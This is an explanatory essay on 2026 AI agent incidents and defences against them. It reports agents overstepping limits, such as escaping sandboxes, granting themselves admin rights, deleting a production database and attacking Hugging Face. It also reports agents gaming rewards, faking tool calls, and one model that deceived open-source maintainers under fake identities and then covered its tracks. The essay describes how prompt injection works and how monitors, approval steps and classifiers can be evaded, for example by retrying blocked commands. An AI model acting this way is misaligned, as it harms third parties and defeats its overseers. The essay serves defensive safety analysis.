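In its report, OpenAI acknowledges that its training contributed to this behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and earned a reward. Another agent had to set the time on a social media post, but its interface had no way to do this, so it gave itself administrator rights, changed the time directly and was also rewarded. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. The company had also trained its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes the improvised message boards grew out of that training. These findings are what one would expect from the reward-hacking experiments,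 although here nobody had chosen flawed tasks on purpose.

OpenAI argues that its products are much safer than these tests suggest. In preliminary experiments, giving a model the instructions and harness from OpenAI's coding product made it less than a hundredth as likely to attack out-of-scope systems during ExploitGym. If that holds up, it is a very large effect for a change that leaves the model's parameters alone. But the remaining risk depends on the original rate. If that were 50%, the reduced rate would be about one in 200, which is still far too high for attacks on other people's systems. OpenAI also designed this evaluation after the incident, so the result may not carry over to situations less like that incident.

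METR's account is the most independent one available, but it has limits. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. OpenAI chose the period they could investigate and could redact non-public information, though METR says its report notes every redaction important to its conclusions. The investigators couldn't run the main model. They had too many transcripts to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, to review them. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked some of their own tool calls. The fakes METR found were small, obvious tests, but it can't rule out subtler ones.

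### AISI's runs on the live internet

In late July 2026, AISI ran 122 attempts at security challenges on two simulated networks, using seven models. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters. The agents took 19 unsanctioned actions during these runs.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 apparently mistook a public open-source project for part of the challenge, according to a diagram from AISI's technical report reproduced in Willison (2026). The model proposed a change containing malicious code to the project, created fake identities to vouch for it, and emailed the project's maintainers under invented names. When someone warned publicly that the code was malware, the model denied it and edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no evidence of real-world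 harm.

The model broke no explicit rule about the internet, because AISI had given it none. AISI says it had previously been "not clear that such instructions were necessary when using models with alignment training", so it had been relying on behavioural training to keep the agents away from real people. Willison finds the result "entirely unsurprising", given that AISI had removed the filters and placed no limits on the network. His criticism of the set-up is fair, but it assumes that nobody should have expected the training to work without those safeguards.

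In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. The mistake can't fully explain the misbehaviour, because agents also misbehaved in other runs where they had everything they needed. AISI doesn't know how far Mythos 5 understood that it was dealing with real people.

AISI's report includes the number of runs, so rates can be calculated. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or about 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44 runs combined. By the rule of three, finding no such actions in 44 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. The figure for Mythos 5 may overstate how often the model starts taking such actions on its own, because one agent left public instructions and accounts for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used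 them.

The behaviour went on for about three days before AISI's security team noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July. The team then stopped all the runs within an hour. Until then, the main protection had been the caution of outsiders, namely the maintainer who said no and a member of the public who opened the suspicious code only in an isolated environment. AISI admits that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases.

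### What case reports leave out

One deletion at PocketOS is almost no evidence of how often coding agents delete databases, because nobody knows how many agents have found a powerful token in the wrong file and left it alone. Even for the attack on Hugging Face, the total number of agents is known only roughly. METR counted about 700 attackers among "tens of thousands" of agents, and OpenAI withheld some of the exact figures. The share that took part would be 3.5% if there were 20,000 agents and less than 1% if there were 90,000.

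The incidents that become public are not a representative sample either. In May, OpenAI's agents were passing messages and getting onto the internet without permission, but the public learned of this only after the attack on Hugging Face. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies and wants developers to log them systematically. METR also admits that it worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. Companies may also have an incentive to publicise incidents. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, some commentators wondered whether the summer's disclosures were stunts to show off powerful models.

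When Crane asked his agent to explain itself, it replied that it had "violated every principle I was given" and had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment. ITPro quotes a security executive who calls this explanation revealing, and many headlines treated it as an admission of guilt. But a model writes such an explanation afterwards, in answer to a question that usually implies it did something wrong. Because it has the record of the run, it can accurately describe what it did and did not do, including that it never opened Railway's documentation. Its explanation is weaker evidence that it really "guessed", since a different model that read the same record might well produce a similar one.

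Anthropic withdrew its first explanation of the Claude incidents because it relied too much on the model's stated beliefs. A better test in the PocketOS case would be to replay the run with a clear statement that the volume held live data, and see how often the agent still deleted it. If the agent usually stopped, that would support its confession that it had made a bad guess, but if it usually deleted the volume anyway, the confession would be wrong about the cause.

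### What they can establish

Of these cases, PocketOS is the strongest counterexample to the claim that training has made agents safe in every situation, because it involved a released model doing ordinary work in a commercial product. It cannot be explained by the unreleased models or disabled filters present in the other cases. The Hugging Face incident also provides some evidence about released models, since at least one GPT-5.6 Sol agent ran code on Hugging Face's production systems, though that agent lacked the filters and instructions that customers' versions have.

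Case reports also show which conditions occurred together. In each of these cases, the agent met an obstacle and had a way around it that nobody had meant it to use. This doesn't establish that the combination causes the failures, because agents must run into obstacles constantly, and many of them probably have too much access as well. Learning whether a condition matters requires comparing the failures with runs that went well.

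According to OpenAI's figures, the 198 tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they were allowed to work. The two effects are hard to separate, because an agent with an impossible task tends to keep working until its budget runs out. Either way, evaluators can act on the finding without knowing the overall failure rate, and AISI is now adding checks that each task can be solved by the intended route.

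## Sandboxes, restricted permissions and enforced rules

If PocketOS's token had not included permission to delete the database, it would have been guaranteed that no agent could delete the database with that token. A system outside the model, such as an operating system or a database server, carries out or rejects each action the model proposes, so the guarantee doesn't depend on estimating how likely the model is to propose a forbidden one.

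A harmful run is possible only if the enforcing part fails or the rules permit the harmful action, so

P(harm) ≤ P(a forbidden action gets through) + P(a permitted action does harm)

If the enforcement mechanism is sound, the first term is zero. The second term still depends on the model's behaviour and can be large if the permissions are broad.

### Four kinds of limit

A sandbox gives an agent its own file system and a restricted network connection. If the agent tries to delete a file outside the sandbox, the operating system returns an error, because the file isn't visible from inside the sandbox. A firewall drops traffic to any address that isn't on an approved list. In its guidance, Anthropic asks firms that test its unreleased models to use a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model's API. The API keys should stay outside the sandbox, where the agent can't read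 them.

Few useful agents can work in such strict isolation. A coding agent has to install packages and a booking agent has to reach airlines, so operators make exceptions, and each exception is a possible way out. The agents that attacked Hugging Face reached the internet through a package store that their sandbox let them use.

Least privilege restricts the actions an agent can take on the systems it can reach. If its credential only permits reading a customer table, the database server will reject a delete command, regardless of who wrote it or why. Short-lived credentials also limit how long access lasts. If a token expires 15 minutes after it is created, an agent that later finds it in an old file cannot use it. An agent can still misuse a fresh token before it expires, since the PocketOS deletion took only nine seconds.

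The hard part of least privilege is predicting what a task will need. An agent that cleans up old accounts must have permission to delete accounts, and that permission also lets it delete the wrong ones. Operators also tend to leave permissions in place. Anthropic says it has reduced the number of accounts, both human and automated, with standing access to systems that hold customer data or model weights.

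Reversible operations let an agent act but keep the result from being final. A storage service can hold deleted files for two days, as Railway now does, and an email program can save an agent's message as a draft. Someone still has to notice the mistake in time, and backups have to be stored where the agent can't delete them. Some actions, such as publishing a password, can't be undone.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a formal version of this idea from control engineering, called the black-box simplex architecture. A capable but untrusted controller runs a machine, with a simpler trusted controller as backup. A verifier checks, a few steps ahead, that the machine will stay in a state from which the trusted controller could recover. If it won't, the trusted controller takes over, so the verifier doesn't have to prove that the capable controller is safe. For a software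 agent, the equivalent might be a harness that lets the agent make any change that a snapshot can undo, and stops it before the first change that a snapshot can't.

Rules that a program checks before each tool call can be more specific than any of these, because the program can inspect the call's arguments. A rule might permit payments under £100 to existing suppliers and reject all others. One such system, Progent, generates its rules from the user's request. According to *CapLite* (2026), which tests several of these designs on small models, Progent always allows certain read-only tools, checks every call and updates the rules after each successful one. The check is an ordinary program and will apply the rules exactly. But if a language model wrote the rules, the check guarantees only that the agent's calls comply with what the model wrote, and a mistake in a rule is as dangerous as a mistake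 in an action. *CapLite* proposes a design without model-written rules for this kind of agent.

Unlike these checks, some defences only change the text the model reads. One repeats the user's request after each piece of outside text so that the model keeps following it. In *CapLite*'s tests on eight models, 969 of 7,432 attacks (about 13%) still succeeded against this defence.

### CaMeL, step by step

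Prompt injection is hard to stop with simple rules. An email assistant needs permission to read and send email, and a rule about sending can't separate messages the user wanted from those prompted by instructions an attacker hid in the inbox. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), addresses this by tracking where every piece of information came from. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works and proposes an extension.

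CaMeL divides the agent between two models. The privileged model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but never the text that the tools return. It writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. The quarantined model receives the untrusted text and extracts information from it, such as an email address, in a fixed format, but it cannot call tools. An interpreter runs the program and records each value's sources and the people who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a security policy, a short Python function that allows or denies the call based on the tool, the arguments and what was recorded about them.

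Suppose a user asks the agent to send a contract to Bob, whose address is somewhere in the project channel. The privileged model might write this plan:

```
messages = read_channel("project")
address  = quarantined_model("Find Bob's email address", messages)
contract = read_file("contract.pdf")
send_email(to=address, attachment=contract)
```

The policy for send_email denies any call whose recipient comes from an untrusted source.

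An attacker has posted a message in the channel telling AI assistants to email the payroll file to Eve. An ordinary agent would read this in the same stream of text as its instructions, and might obey. In CaMeL, the privileged model finished the plan before the system opened the channel. The plan contains no step that reads the payroll file, and the message can't add one.

The attacker could instead post a message that gives Eve's address as Bob's new one. The quarantined model would then return Eve's address, and the plan would send her the contract without the attacker having changed the plan. Separating the two models does not prevent this, but the policy blocks it because the record for the address lists the channel and the quarantined model as sources, and neither is trusted under the policy. The interpreter therefore denies the call. If the user had typed Bob's address in the request,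 the interpreter would have allowed the contract to be sent there.

The interpreter would also deny the call if nobody had attacked the channel and the address really was Bob's, because the two cases have identical records and a rule based on sources cannot distinguish them. The user must then supply the address or approve the message.

### What CaMeL guarantees

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call the central property control-flow integrity, which means that the agent's choice and sequence of tool calls stay within a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. If the interpreter works, this holds for every possible output of the quarantined model. Untrusted text can still affect which of the plan's branches the agent follows. For example, if the plan is to pay an invoice when it is overdue, a forged due date can trigger the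 payment.

The guarantee follows from the system's structure rather than from a machine-checked proof of the software. Nikolaou and colleagues note that Debenedetti and colleagues listed the lack of formal treatment as a limitation.

Control-flow integrity protects against instructions planted in the agent's data, but not against a bad plan. If the privileged model responds to a legitimate request with a program that wipes a database, control-flow integrity still holds, because the program came from trusted input. Only a policy about deletion could stop it. Nobody had injected anything in Anthropic's four security incidents, so control-flow integrity alone would not have ruled them out. Much of the trouble in those incidents began when an agent met an obstacle and improvised. A plan written in advance leaves less room for that, but it also makes the agent worse at dealing with ordinary surprises.

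Nikolaou and colleagues measured how much work CaMeL still gets done. They ran it on the 97 ordinary tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that covers office work, banking, team chat and travel. With Claude Haiku 4.5 writing the plans, CaMeL completed 49 tasks. In another 22, it allowed a plan that didn't do what the user wanted, and the researchers think a stronger model would do better on these. CaMeL blocked at least 17 of the remaining 26, even though none of the tasks involved an attack. A better planner might avoid some of these blocks by finding another route, but not if the only copy of an address it needs is in untrusted text.

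### The successors and their costs

CaMeL checks a call only when the agent is about to make it, so the agent may work for an hour before CaMeL detects that the last step breaks a rule. CaMeL also has no natural way to express rules about a whole run. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the plan, which is a program, before any tool runs. It converts the plan into a finite set of states, one for each point in the plan, and labels each state with the tool called there and the origin of its arguments. A model checker, which examines every path through these states, then looks for one that breaks a rule. If it finds one, the privileged model receives a description of the path and tries to repair the plan. The method assumes that a loop could run any number of times, so it may reject some safe plans.

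The researchers wrote seven rules for an agent that handles security alerts, and a plan to break each one. CaMeLoT caught all seven plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. This was expected, because the researchers had chosen rules that CaMeL can't easily express. CaMeLoT's checks can't replace CaMeL's, because CaMeLoT could fully express only 22 of the 28 security policies from CaMeL's own tests. The other six depended partly or entirely on facts known only once the plan runs.

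One of the seven rules shows how easily a formal rule can miss its purpose. Its description is "Human approval before strong action", and a strong action includes cutting a computer off from the network. In simplified form, the formula is

always (isolate_host ⇒ approval has been requested)

A plan satisfies this formula if it calls the tool that requests approval at some point before it isolates the computer, even if nobody approves. The researchers' example of a safe plan requests approval and then isolates the computer without checking the answer. Unless the request tool waits for a yes before it returns, the model checker could prove that a plan obeys the rule, and the agent could still isolate a computer after a person had refused.

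Peters-Gill and colleagues examined another gap, which appears when agents delegate to other agents. They built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. The coordinating agent got the applicants' details from a database agent, had its quarantined model summarise them, and put the summary in its instructions to a notification agent. An attacker had hidden a request in the database to email the details to an outside address. The coordinator's privileged model never received this text. But the notification agent treats the coordinator as its user, so its privileged model processed the summary as a trusted instruction and added the email to its plan.

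Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this weakness extends beyond the example. Even when each agent keeps its own guarantee, the system as a whole has none if it is a hierarchy of two or more agents, at least one tool returns untrusted text, and users can ask for results to flow freely from one call to the next. If the agent that reads the text has another agent below it, some request will make it pass the text down as part of an instruction. If it has only an agent above it, that agent can receive the text and send it back down in a second instruction.

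Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each agent two channels to the agents below it, one for instructions and one for data that the receiving agent's privileged model can't see. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The researchers tested multi-CaMeL on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, making 949 attacks on each model in each configuration.

| Model | Successful attacks, no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
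|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack with no protection except its training, so on test results alone it looks as safe as multi-CaMeL. By the rule of three, both records are compatible with a true success rate of about 0.3% for attacks like these. Multi-CaMeL's structure also gives a reason to expect that new attacks will fail to add tool calls, which unprotected GPT-5.5 lacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's score may reflect the particular attacks in the benchmark. They note that in a large red-teaming exercise, attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every frontier model included. However, Peters-Gill and colleagues ran all their own tests without security policies,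 so they did not test the part of CaMeL that would stop a planned message from going to the wrong address.

The protection made the agents less useful. On 112 multi-step professional tasks from another benchmark, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest. This is partly because the privileged model has to write code to handle results it hasn't seen. The agents performed reasonably only after the researchers added an exact description of each tool's output format. *ToolFence* (2026), a paper on authorising individual tool calls, found CaMeL significantly slower than lighter defences.

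The strongest models lost less, which suggests that this kind of enforcement may reduce success less as models improve. But five models is a small sample, and on the AgentDojo tasks the losses did not shrink steadily with ability. A firm that would lose 13 points of success might also switch the protection off.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

CaMeL's policies are about tool calls and the origin of their arguments. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes to check the consequences too. An AI system's outputs would pass through three components before they reached the outside world. The world model describes mathematically how an output would affect the system's surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier tries to prove that the output meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a certificate that other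 people can check. In a probabilistic version, the verifier has to establish that

P(specification violated | world model, output) ≤ ε

for some small ε that people have agreed on in advance. There are weaker versions as well. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the proposal, includes estimates that only approach a correct bound as the computer spends more time on them.

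The world model can be inexact as long as it is a sound over-approximation, which means that it includes everything that could really happen and perhaps some things that couldn't. For example, an agent might propose to delete every file whose name starts with "temp" when the specification forbids deleting patient records. Without listing the files, the verifier can approve the command if the record system never gives patient records such names. If the system might, the verifier rejects the command, even if no such record exists that day. The verifier therefore blocks some useful actions but never lets a harmful one through.

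Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. For example, engineers of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, used a verification tool to guarantee that bugs in the landing software would not make it fail. The guarantee didn't cover the landing itself, or even a faulty transistor in the computer that ran the software. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for about 20% of the total risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

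He also argues that a world model needs accurate data about the starting state, which are often the hardest part to get. He thinks that proving a newly designed virus harmless would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, leading researchers could simulate one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes the objection more briefly in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, saying of the problem that the framework has "just moved it around a bit". Somebody still has to show that the world model matches reality, and he would rather put that effort into working out directly what could go wrong. He still wants formal verification in a wider portfolio of approaches.

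The defence accepts that the guarantees are about a model of the world, but argues that the model doesn't need so much detail. It suggests rejecting the virus if any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell. That rule would also reject some useful gene therapies, but it wouldn't require simulating a body. A monitor can compare events with the model's predictions and switch to a more cautious system when they differ. The defence adds that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that this one at least requires people to write them down. This is a fair point against training, because nobody can inspect how a trained model has interpreted a written principle.

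Both sides accept that the method has limits. Its defenders don't consider it promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open to specify safety formally, or for problems that depend on what individual people do. They suggest electrical grids and supply chains as better uses. For language-model agents, the method suits some actions better than others. A database follows written rules, so a model of what a delete command will do can be nearly exact, and Dickson's objection is much weaker than for a virus. The effect of an email, however, depends on the person who reads it. Even for the database, a perfect world model can't supply the specification, because it contains nothing about whether the administrator wanted user 7731 deleted.

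The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded a programme based on the larger proposal. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, the original aim in 2024 was to show that advanced AI could be economically valuable under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind verifiable "gatekeepers". In a November interview (ARIA, 2025), the programme's director described cancelling the selection for one of its main tracks and widening another into a general toolkit for mathematical assurance, including software and hardware verification. Since May 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* has described the programme as focused on this toolkit and its use in cybersecurity. ARIA attributes the change to the rapid progress of frontier AI, not to the critics' arguments, but the programme has moved towards software, where world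 models are easiest to get right.

### Wrong settings and unknown flaws

The parts that enforce the rules failed several times in 2026. The simplest cause is a wrong setting, like the one that left the internet connection open in Anthropic's incidents. A model that misbehaves once in 100,000 runs does no harm in the others, but an open connection removes the protection from every run until somebody closes it. The agent's ordinary work may show no sign that the protection is gone.

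On 31 August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. It had needed several more layers, including explicit limits in the prompt, a procedure for confirming that a sandbox is closed, and monitoring that can intervene during a run. It had watched some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

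The company had begun a large security effort in April. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default and required internal services to verify each other's identity. The company says it overlooked evaluations in this work, especially those run by other firms.

After the incidents, Anthropic paused its cybersecurity evaluations and added a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment or for unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags a tool call, it blocks the call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This adds protection, but the classifier is a model that can make mistakes, so it can't guarantee that every such action will be blocked.

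Anthropic also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow new rules. Before each evaluation, testers should check the sandbox's configuration by having the model first look for weaknesses and then try to escape, under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. They should also confirm that each exercise has a solution. Prompts should give the network limit as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") rather than a fact ("You do not have internet access"). If somebody has set up the network wrongly, the instruction still applies, but a false statement that the model has no access may lead it to conclude that the real websites it finds are simulated.

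Anthropic used automated monitors to search its recent internal evaluations and found no run in which a model had broken out of the company's own sandbox tooling to reach forbidden outside systems, though the monitors may have missed some cases. It did find several misconfigurations that models had used, but none led to a compromise outside the sandbox. This suggests that small errors in setting up sandboxes are common even at a company that is looking for them.

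A correctly configured sandbox can also contain a flaw that nobody knows about. OpenAI's agents escaped through such a flaw before they attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic says this persuaded it to strengthen the sandbox itself. Anthropic moved its high-risk cybersecurity tests to stronger isolation, and it now has unreleased models attack the software that separates its virtual machines so it can fix the flaws they find. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to harden and attack its own research environments, and widened its monitoring during the pause.

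These tests have the same weakness as tests of a model. If a model fails to escape in 1,000 attempts, that puts an upper limit on the escape rate only for that model with that amount of time, and a more capable model may quickly find a flaw that the first one missed. But engineers can make enforcing software small enough to verify, which is an advantage over a neural network. They have proved the correctness of an entire operating-system kernel, seL4, the core program that controls what other programs can access. Such proofs have taken a great deal of skilled labour, and most sandboxes rely on far larger software that nobody has verified. A proof about the kernel also wouldn't protect an operator who gives the agent the wrong permissions.

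### Harm through permitted actions

An agent can do harm with actions that the rules permit, even when the rules are enforced perfectly. This happened at PocketOS, where the token allowed deletion, and when Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to the police. A rule against submitting forms would have prevented the tip, but it would also have blocked much of what people want a web agent to do.

Permitted actions can also be harmful in combination. An agent may have permission to read private files and to open web pages, and neither permission may seem dangerous to the person who grants it. Together they let the agent leak a file by writing its contents into the address of a page it visits. CaMeL can block this if a policy covers web requests, because it records who may read the file and applies the same limits to the address. A rule that checks each call separately, without such records,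 would treat the request as an ordinary page visit.

A very capable system might hide information or harmful effects in an answer that passes every check. Defenders of Guaranteed Safe AI propose requiring the verifier to prove that the answer is the only correct one. The system could then only give that answer or decline, so its choice would convey at most one bit of information. This could work for a calculation with a single right result, but it doesn't suit an agent that writes emails or code, which has to choose among thousands of acceptable answers.

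## Human and automated approval of actions

If an operator can't write a rule that separates the right deletions from the wrong ones, they can make the agent wait for permission instead. At an approval step, the harness holds a tool call, shows it to a reviewer and runs it only if the reviewer agrees. If the reviewer refuses, the model receives the refusal as the result of its call and has to find another way or stop.

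The harness has to enforce approval, because a model can ignore an instruction to ask for it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to. An approval step in the harness would have held each deletion until she approved it, whatever the model did.

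### When approval prevents harm

For an approval step to prevent harm, the harmful action has to reach the reviewer, who has to understand its effect from what the prompt shows, and has to be attentive and free to refuse. The share of harmful actions that the step stops is therefore a product:

P(stopped) = P(shown to reviewer) × P(understood, if shown) × P(refused, if understood)

If each factor is 80%, the step stops only about half of the harmful actions.

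The first two factors are often low in practice. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems that agents caused with files, and finds that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative (some reports had both problems). For example, an agent might ask for permission to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

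Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that how closely people checked an agent depended on their trust in it, the importance of the task, time pressure and the consequences of the action.

### The base-rate problem

Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a reviewer rejects 90% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones. Out of 10,000 requests, the reviewer will reject an average of about 500 harmless ones and 0.9 harmful ones, so only about one in 550 rejections is correct.

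This reviewer is very good by the standards of the experiments below, but would still let through 10 of the 100 harmful actions in a million requests. The reviewer would also learn from experience that refusals are almost always mistakes. The easiest way to reduce these false alarms is to approve more readily, which also lets through more harmful actions.

Approval rates are also hard to interpret when harm is rare. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.99% of these requests, but so would a reviewer who refused one harmless request and approved everything else, including the harmful one. A high approval rate is therefore weak evidence of carelessness unless you know how many requests should have been refused.

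### What users approve

Most of the data on real use come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of its permission prompts, and the later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Anthropic takes this contrast as a sign that many people approve permission prompts without thinking. That is plausible, but people can also reject a plan because they prefer a different design, which has little to do with safety.

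Many users turn off prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had used the mode that bypasses permissions or had clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Some users had written rules that allow any Python script to run, which in practice allows almost anything.

New Claude Code users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and this share passes 40% by 750 sessions, according to a Blockchain News report on Anthropic's usage research. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to be moving from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when needed. This can correct an agent that drifts off course, but it is too slow to stop a deletion that takes nine seconds. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) notes that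 part of the shift may come from Claude Code's default settings, which at the time required users to approve each action. Users may have changed those settings to give the agent more independence as they learned what it could do.

Independent evidence supports this. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, so developers who were careful with code were not reliably careful with actions. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70%, compared with 43% of the others). Wu and colleagues suggest that heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more carelessly,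 though the difference remained after they adjusted for agent use. The data are self-reported and come from volunteers, not a representative sample.

### What people catch

Human-factors researchers have studied monitoring work for decades. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth found that people watching a display for rare signals missed more of them after about half an hour. Later researchers described automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's proposals without checking them enough. Wu and colleagues cite research showing that people pay less attention to warnings they see repeatedly, and monitor automation less closely when they are busy with something else. Both findings apply to a developer who repeatedly approves an agent's commands while working on a project.

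Anthropic measured how often people refuse dangerous actions in an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each coding session, the company's research vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run anything dangerous. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts. Some of this difference may be a selection effect, since people who click quickly see more prompts.

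Knowing they were being evaluated might have made the testers more careful, but they were working in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was about to replace the prompts. Even if people working on their own systems caught dangerous commands three times as often, they would still miss more than half.

### A classifier in the person's place

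Anthropic's replacement, auto mode, uses a classifier to decide whether each action may run. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026, and by November interactive sessions on every plan started in it, with some exceptions.

Most actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code automatically allows tools that only read or search files. It also allows edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect and undo through version control. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to the classifier, a language model that works in two stages. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same information and makes the final decision.

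The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, as Mythos 5's reasoning did with another monitor. It removes the tool results because they may contain an attacker's instructions. As a result, the classifier can't always identify where the agent got something. If an agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier's input may not show whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up.

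In Anthropic's first published tests, the full system blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to have the project's history overwritten. Li and Zhao raise the same difficulty about trained models, and moving the decision to a second model does not remove it.

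If one action in 10,000 were harmful, a system with these rates would wrongly block about 40 of every 10,000 actions and stop an average of 0.83 harmful ones. That is far fewer wrong blocks than the 500 in the earlier example, and each is less disruptive because Claude usually tries another approach without interrupting anyone.

Auto mode also did much better than the testers in Anthropic's experiment, blocking 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. These included most of the commands that people stopped. Of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, people stopped only 6, or about 5%, compared with 13.6% overall. Adding the human reviewer would have raised the total blocked from 937 to 943. Butler and Finelli's warning against assuming that two checks fail independently seems to apply here too.

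Evidence from real use is less clear. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and another model graded the harm.

Attackers can lower the classifier's success rate. Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, and the classifier initially missed 12% of them. Anthropic then reduced the miss rate to 7%, and the improvement extended to attacks that Anthropic had not seen. In a separate test of hidden instructions, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. That result provides little evidence about the classifier, because attacks on the same models without it succeeded only 0.09% of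 the time on average.

A blocked agent can also try again. If the classifier misses 11% of dangerous commands and each attempt is independent, an agent that tries 20 versions of a command has a 90% chance of getting one through. Claude Code therefore asks the user to take over after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, or ends the run if no user is present. Even with only three attempts, the agent would have about a 30% chance of success. Anthropic acknowledges that any probabilistic defence has a miss rate above zero.

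### The classifier on three incidents

Anthropic tested the auto-mode classifier on transcripts of three of the incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems. The classifier would have denied 66% of the actions in the Mythos 5 transcript, 55% in the Opus 4.7 transcript and 7% in the research model's.

Anthropic thinks the third figure was so low because that run looked unusually like an ordinary capture-the-flag exercise, and the classifier had been instructed not to block activity intended as part of one. The exception is reasonable, since security testers could hardly work without it. But it meant the classifier had to judge whether the target was part of the exercise, which the research model had already got wrong. The classifier's restricted view may have made this harder, because most of the evidence about who owned a machine would have been in the tool results.

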